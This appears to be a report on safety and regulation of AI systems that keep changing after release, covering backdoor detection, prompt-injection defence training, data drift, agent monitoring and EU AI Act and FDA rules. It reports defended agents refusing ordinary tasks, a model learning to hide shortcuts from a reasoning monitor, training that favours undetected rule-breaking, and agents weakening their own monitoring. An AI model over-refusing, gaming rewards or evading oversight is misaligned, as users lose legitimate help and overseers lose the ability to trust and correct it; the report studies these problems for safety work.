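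The rates can't be used to rank the methods, because each team planted its own backdoors in its own models. They also make the methods look more useful than they would be on a site where most models are clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a site checks 100,000 models with a method as accurate as the language-model inspector. It would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,190 clean ones. Only one flagged model in 27 would have a backdoor, so people would still have to investigate many clean models.

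Some backdoors may be impossible to find. Khilar cites proofs that someone who sets a network's parameters directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. These proofs cover only particular kinds of network. Kaneko argues that backdoors planted through poisoned data are different, because if training can learn a trigger from examples, an inspector with the parameters should be able to reconstruct it. Khilar's 14 successes are consistent with this argument, but the two successful attacks show that a particular inspection method can still fail.

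Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, so an owner who finds one may have to discard the model.

### Training that teaches a new shortcut

Developers also try to prevent attacks by training agents to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, files and other material they read. They fine-tune the model on examples with and without such attacks. If certain words or formats are more common in the attacks, the model can learn to react to those rather than to the hidden instructions themselves.

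In March 2026, Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested agents that had received this kind of training on 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They compared two defences called StruQ and SecAlign, and a version of SecAlign from Meta. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Defence | Usable first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
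| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

The agents with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of tasks, before reading any outside material that could have contained an attack. Those with StruQ mostly produced commands that the software could not read, while those with SecAlign refused to use the tools. When asked to find a quarterly report, one agent replied that it could not work with files, although it had a tool for doing so.

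Llama with StruQ failed at the first step more than 75% of the time but still completed 80.4% of the tasks, presumably because it recovered on later attempts. Mistral with SecAlign, by contrast, usually repeated the same refusal until it ran out of steps.

Other tests suggest that the defended models learned shortcuts based on wording. Agents with StruQ or SecAlign refused between 25% and 71% of harmless technical passages containing phrases such as "bypass certificate validation", while the undefended models refused none. Llama refused 82.7% of attacks without a defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. Malicious instructions encoded to hide the usual words got past these two defences more than 80% of the time.

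The damage to security may be smaller than that drop in refusals suggests. These defences mainly target instructions hidden in other material, but some of the attacks were harmful requests made directly by the user, such as one presented as research for a novel. Li and Zhao also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Meta's version completed almost as many tasks as undefended Llama, so the loss of ability is avoidable, but a developer who measured only how many attacks an agent rejected would miss that loss.

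### When the inputs change and when the relation changes

Drift can make a model wrong even if it was sound at release. For the lender, drift may be a change in the inputs, as when different people apply, or a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as when the same kind of people repay differently.

Lenders often track the inputs with the population stability index (PSI). They divide applicants into bands, by income for example, and compare the expected share in each band, e, with the actual share, a:

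PSI = sum over bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose half of the applicants used to have student debt and half did not, and the split is now 60/40. The index is

0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means the distribution is stable and one above 0.25 means a major change, so a PSI of 0.04 would not raise an alarm.

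Now suppose the split stays at 50/50 but student loan payments restart after a long pause. The default rate among borrowers with student debt rises from 5% to 15%, while everyone else stays at 5%. On 10,000 loans, defaults double from 500 to 1,000. The PSI is zero because the index doesn't measure outcomes.

The PSI can also raise false alarms. If the split moved from 50/50 to 80/20 and both groups repaid as before, the PSI would be 0.42, well into the range for a major change, even though the model's predictions for each group would still be right. Small samples can cause false alarms too. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 0.09.

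To detect a change in the relation, the lender has to compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If the model predicts 5% and the true rate is now 10%, about 400 loans with known outcomes would be enough to show the difference clearly. But those outcomes take months to arrive, and the lender will have approved many more loans by then. Missed first payments give an earlier signal, but they do not reveal borrowers who get into trouble in the second year.

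An agent can change while its inputs and the outside world stay the same, so its owner should also repeat a fixed set of safety tests as it learns. A small set can miss rare misbehaviour. If an agent has started to misbehave in 1% of cases, 100 tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 tests have about a 5% chance. Running the tests on a copy of the agent with its current memory prevents the original from learning from them.

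### Reviewing what agents do

An owner can check an agent's actions before they take effect instead of waiting for the next round of tests. It is now common to use a language model for this, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action. It may check for honest mistakes, unauthorised actions or unapproved strategies. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many such techniques are poorly understood.

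Reviewing every action means running a second model alongside the first, and small error rates add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 200, it will interrupt 63% of tasks that take 200 actions. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces these interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. For instance, if someone has planted a false preference in its memory, recommending the wrong supplier looks like ordinary work. In 2026, some agents weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them.

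### Reading an agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and show why it took an action that looks harmless. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that the text may leave out what drove an answer. Google found by accident that training can make this worse.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without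 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a great improvement. Treating the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts roughly shows what it would have missed. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model took about 11 without openly discussing them. By the end, it took 126 and did not openly discuss about 46 of them. The number it openly discussed fell only from 89 to 80, so the model had mostly learned to write less about its shortcuts.

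In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any product. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty on actions can create a similar incentive. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for finishing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. Suppose an agent finishes 20% of its tasks when it follows the rules and 90% when it breaks one, and earns 1 point for each task it finishes. If the monitor catches 30% of violations and each one caught loses the agent 1 point, the agent averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points per task by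 breaking a rule, compared with 0.2 by following the rules.

Tripling the penalty brings that down to zero, so the agent now gets more reward for honesty. But if it finds another violation that the monitor catches only 5% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. Training will then favour violations that the monitor misses. Baum concludes that better monitors help but do not remove the incentive to break the rule, and that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evasion. The argument is theoretical and depends on the agent trying the hidden violation during training, but a model did move in that direction in the Google run.

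To avoid teaching a model evasion, a developer can use the monitor only to block actions and alert people, never to set the reward. Training then still rewards any shortcut that the scorer misses, even if the monitor detects it. Fixing the task or the scorer can stop that, but someone has to work out what went wrong each time.

Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity instead of relying on its written output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers fitted to this activity could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, ranking such cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time. The classifiers worked without any information about the trigger. However, researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and unwanted behaviour that a model picked up in training might produce different internal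 activity.

Such alternatives may soon matter more. In their tests of new models, Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor agents. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. Developers may also miss a weakness because nobody has measured it yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and that the test that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

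## What do laws and standards require of a model that keeps changing?

Safety tests describe the version of a system that the testers examined. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an article from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that approval therefore rests on the assumption that people will keep using the version that passed.

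Most language models still meet that condition. Developers train a model, freeze its parameters, test it and release it, and the results hold until the next version. Continual learning would end this, because the model would keep learning from its users after the tests. The article's example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction could gradually refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it. Repeating the tests only partly solves this, because an assistant that learns from every conversation may also learn how to pass them.

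The article makes four proposals. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from its tested state and require new tests if it passes that limit. They could make companies log what a model learns after release. They could require designs that separate the parts responsible for safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Or they could replace one-off approval with continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model's behaviour in real time. According to the article, "none of these are fully developed".

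Shao and colleagues' experiments with agents show some of the difficulties. Saved strategies alone made their coding agent much less likely to refuse malware requests, so the change in a model's parameters is a poor measure for a drift limit. The limit would have to apply to behaviour, such as the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the agent refuses. The result is also a problem for the idea of separate parts, because the agent's model was already completely separate from its memory. A log would have recorded the strategies, but a reader might have seen nothing wrong with them because they were about repairing software.

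The test results of an agent with a memory can already go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this problem sound more distant than it is. It does not count memory as continual learning, because the model's parameters stay the same, and it thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for the leading models.

The article also says that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and using it. This is only partly true of the Act, which has several provisions for systems that keep learning.

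### Data, feedback loops and poisoning in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law. Most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, and fall on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI that is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk.

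Article 10 requires providers to use datasets that are "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025). Meng's analysis showed that a provider cannot meet that standard just by collecting more records.

*Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and to examine the data for bias. Under such a rule, the developer of the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have had to write down that it was using cost to represent medical need. That record would have shown a reviewer where to look for bias, though it would not have corrected the program.

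A company has to know who belongs to each group to compare how a model treats them, but EU privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must control access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to organisations whose systems are not high-risk, but does not require them to look for bias.

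The European Commission's official online text of *Article 15* covers feedback loops and attacks. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must remove or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender could reduce this risk by approving a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. The article does not prescribe a method or a sample size.

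A lender that freezes its model but trains each year's replacement on the previous model's decisions creates a slower version of the same loop. Article 15's rule on feedback may not cover it, since no single version learns after release. Article 10 probably does, because the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives such loops as a reason to examine the training data for bias.

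Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning, tampered model components and adversarial examples, "where appropriate". No known method reliably finds every backdoor, so a provider could argue that almost any reasonable effort was appropriate.

### Changes the provider describes in advance

A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it and, under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, again after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* gives a new purpose or software architecture as examples.

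As an exception, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it at the start and described it in the technical documentation. Suppose a provider states that its credit model will refit its parameters every month, and that approval rates for certain groups will stay within three percentage points of their tested values. The model could then keep learning within those limits without a new assessment. This is close to the drift limit proposed in Oxford, except that the provider chooses the limit.

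For most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit assessment, the provider assesses its own system. Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessment in some cases.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the requirements. According to the Commission's *Recital 155*, this monitoring is partly meant to deal with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system too, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks.

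### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said the main reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The postponement covers the definition of a high-risk system and the main duties, including those in Articles 10, 15 and 26. It does not cover Articles 43 and 72, which are in other parts of the Act. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the definition applies.

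Older systems get a longer exemption. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A company that sells a single copy of a loan agent in November 2027 can therefore go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

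### One medical device and its change plan

The maker of a medical device approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to apply again before changing it. The maker can instead describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorises together with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change then needs no further application if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

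The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives voluntary advice on writing a plan, but the limits of an authorised plan are binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in a legal summary that some modifications still require a new submission.

In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised Fibresolve, software that checks chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One part of Fibresolve's plan lists the kinds of change that its maker, IMVARIA, may make, and the other sets out how the company must develop and test them. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) study an update made under this plan. IMVARIA staff helped to write the paper.

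The first version used only the scan. The second adds a neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of this information is missing, the software uses the first version.

The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The update had to meet the same two targets as the original device:

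| | Target | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | More than 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | More than 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The update also had to be "non-inferior", meaning here that the data had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure. For detection, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The second version may therefore be no better than the first, but it is very unlikely to be much worse, and the plan did not require an improvement.

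The fixed targets matter because a 10-point margin alone would allow real losses. If each update only had to be non-inferior to the previous one, three updates that each lost 4 points might all pass, leaving the device 12 points worse. Comparing each update with the originally authorised version, as the company did here, also prevents this.

The patients' data date from 2005 to 2018, so the results cannot show whether drift has made the software work less well on today's patients and scanners. Reusing the same 300 patients makes the comparison fair, but if a company tried many updates on them and kept the best, some of the apparent improvement would be luck.

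A plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Researchers have also used a version of Fibresolve to predict deaths from lung disease. Selling it for that purpose would presumably be a new use and need fresh approval.

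Fibresolve does not learn between updates. Devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI. The plans have therefore been tested mainly on occasional, deliberate updates, which are much easier to control than continual learning.

Few companies use these plans even for that purpose. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements that the FDA recommends: a list of changes, a method for making them, an assessment of their impact and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify the barriers. Part of the reason may be that the FDA issued its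 first final guidance on these plans only in December 2024.

### Guidance for banks and on security

A US bank does not need this kind of approval for a credit model, but it does have guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, replaced a version from 2011. It describes good practice as having independent experts challenge a model, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. A bank that did this would eventually notice a change like the restart of student loan payments.

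The guidance is voluntary. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

More importantly for changing systems, the guidance excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and evolving quickly. It leaves banks to control these under their own policies. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of US national banks, says that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The notice also withdrew 1997 guidance on how examiners should review credit scoring models. For now, the current guidance leaves out the systems most likely to change by themselves, though it is reasonable to wait for information before writing detailed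 rules.

Security guidance is voluntary too. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a classification of attacks that also describes defences. In May 2025 the National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect alterations, and watching for drift. A European provider could use both documents to help decide which defences are "appropriate" under Article 15.

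The EU's new rules deal with agents only briefly. The July 2026 amendments list codes for the kinds of AI that an outside assessment body is competent to check. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, and another covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". These codes help match assessors to systems, but they set no requirements for an agent's memory.

### A loan agent whose memory drifts

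Suppose a software company first sells a loan agent to a European bank in 2028. The agent runs on another company's language model, whose parameters are frozen, but it saves a note on how each loan turned out. When the software company assessed the agent, the agent approved half of the applicants with short credit histories. Then a few borrowers with short histories happen to default. The agent reads the notes about them whenever a similar person applies, so it refuses more of these applicants, which leaves it with fewer notes about repayments. A year later it approves only 40% of them, although they are as likely to repay as before.

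The rules for learning systems may not apply to an agent that decides differently because of its notes, since nobody retrained the model. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to fit such an agent, but a court might read it more narrowly.

The bank is best placed to notice, because it must monitor the agent and sees every decision. With 1,000 such applicants before the change and 1,000 after it, a fall of 10 points is far more than chance would explain. But the bank will see the fall only if it tracks applicants with short credit histories as a group. It may also have trouble working out when the fall began. If it keeps logs for only the required six months, it will have deleted the decisions from before the drift.

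The software company also has a duty to monitor the agent, but the bank holds much of the data it needs. Once the company learns of the problem, it has to correct the agent, perhaps by deleting the misleading notes. It also has to decide whether it had described this change in advance. If it promised in its documents that approval rates would stay within three points of the tested values, the agent has clearly gone outside that range, and the company should carry out a new assessment. If it wrote only that the agent "learns from experience", it is much less clear whether the description covers this change.

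National authorities would supervise both companies. If the software company had also built the language model, the EU's AI Office would supervise the software company instead, while national authorities would still supervise the bank. If another company had built the language model, that company would have little to correct, since its model had not changed.

The outcome depends heavily on where and when the company sells the agent, and on what the agent does:

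| Case | Main rule | Who has to notice and act |
|---|---|---|
| Loan agent first sold in the EU in 2028 | AI Act, binding | The bank and the provider both monitor; the provider corrects the agent |
| The same agent first sold in the EU in November 2027 | AI Act, but exempt from the high-risk duties | Nobody under those duties, unless the design changes significantly |
| Loan agent at a US bank | Guidance that is voluntary and excludes agents | The bank, under its own policies and general law |
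| Diagnostic agent sold as a medical device in the US | FDA authorisation, binding | The manufacturer, which needs fresh approval for changes outside its plan |
| Customer service agent that starts giving unrequested refunds | Probably not high-risk under the AI Act | The company that uses it, out of self-interest |

The second case is the most worrying. The notes change the agent's decisions, but arguably not its design, which was always to save and read notes. An exemption meant to spare older products from new paperwork could therefore cover an agent that has become very different from the one first sold.

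### Cost, vagueness and enforcement

Neither the Act nor the FDA requires a full assessment after every change, which would be impossible for a company whose agent changes every day. A provider that sets limits in advance can run a smaller set of tests as the system changes, and Article 72 requires monitoring only in proportion to the risk. The European Union did find that the Act had brought a heavier burden than expected, largely because standards and authorities were late, and it has allowed smaller companies to use simpler documentation. The burden is therefore a stronger argument against careless rules than against monitoring itself. Still, most makers of medical AI have not used the FDA's plans, which suggests that writing one may take more work than it saves for many of them.

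Vagueness is a more serious problem at present. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in Article 15. There is a good case for keeping the law general, since it covers everything from exam marking to credit scoring, and standards can supply the numbers, as Fibresolve's plan did for one device. However, the standards are late, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

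Enforcement is hardest when a system gets worse slowly. *AEGIS* notes that gradual deterioration is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. In the EU, the provider of a credit system assesses its own product and gathers its own monitoring data, so an authority may not learn of a problem that the provider has not looked for.

The amended Act gives the AI Office strong powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, require the company to keep data, and inspect business premises. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. With access to the system, officials would not have to rely on the provider's own tests.

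But an order to keep data can preserve only what still exists. To measure how far the loan agent had drifted, an authority would need the agent's memory as it was at the first assessment, or at least a full record of its behaviour then. The current memory and six months of logs would show only what the agent does now.
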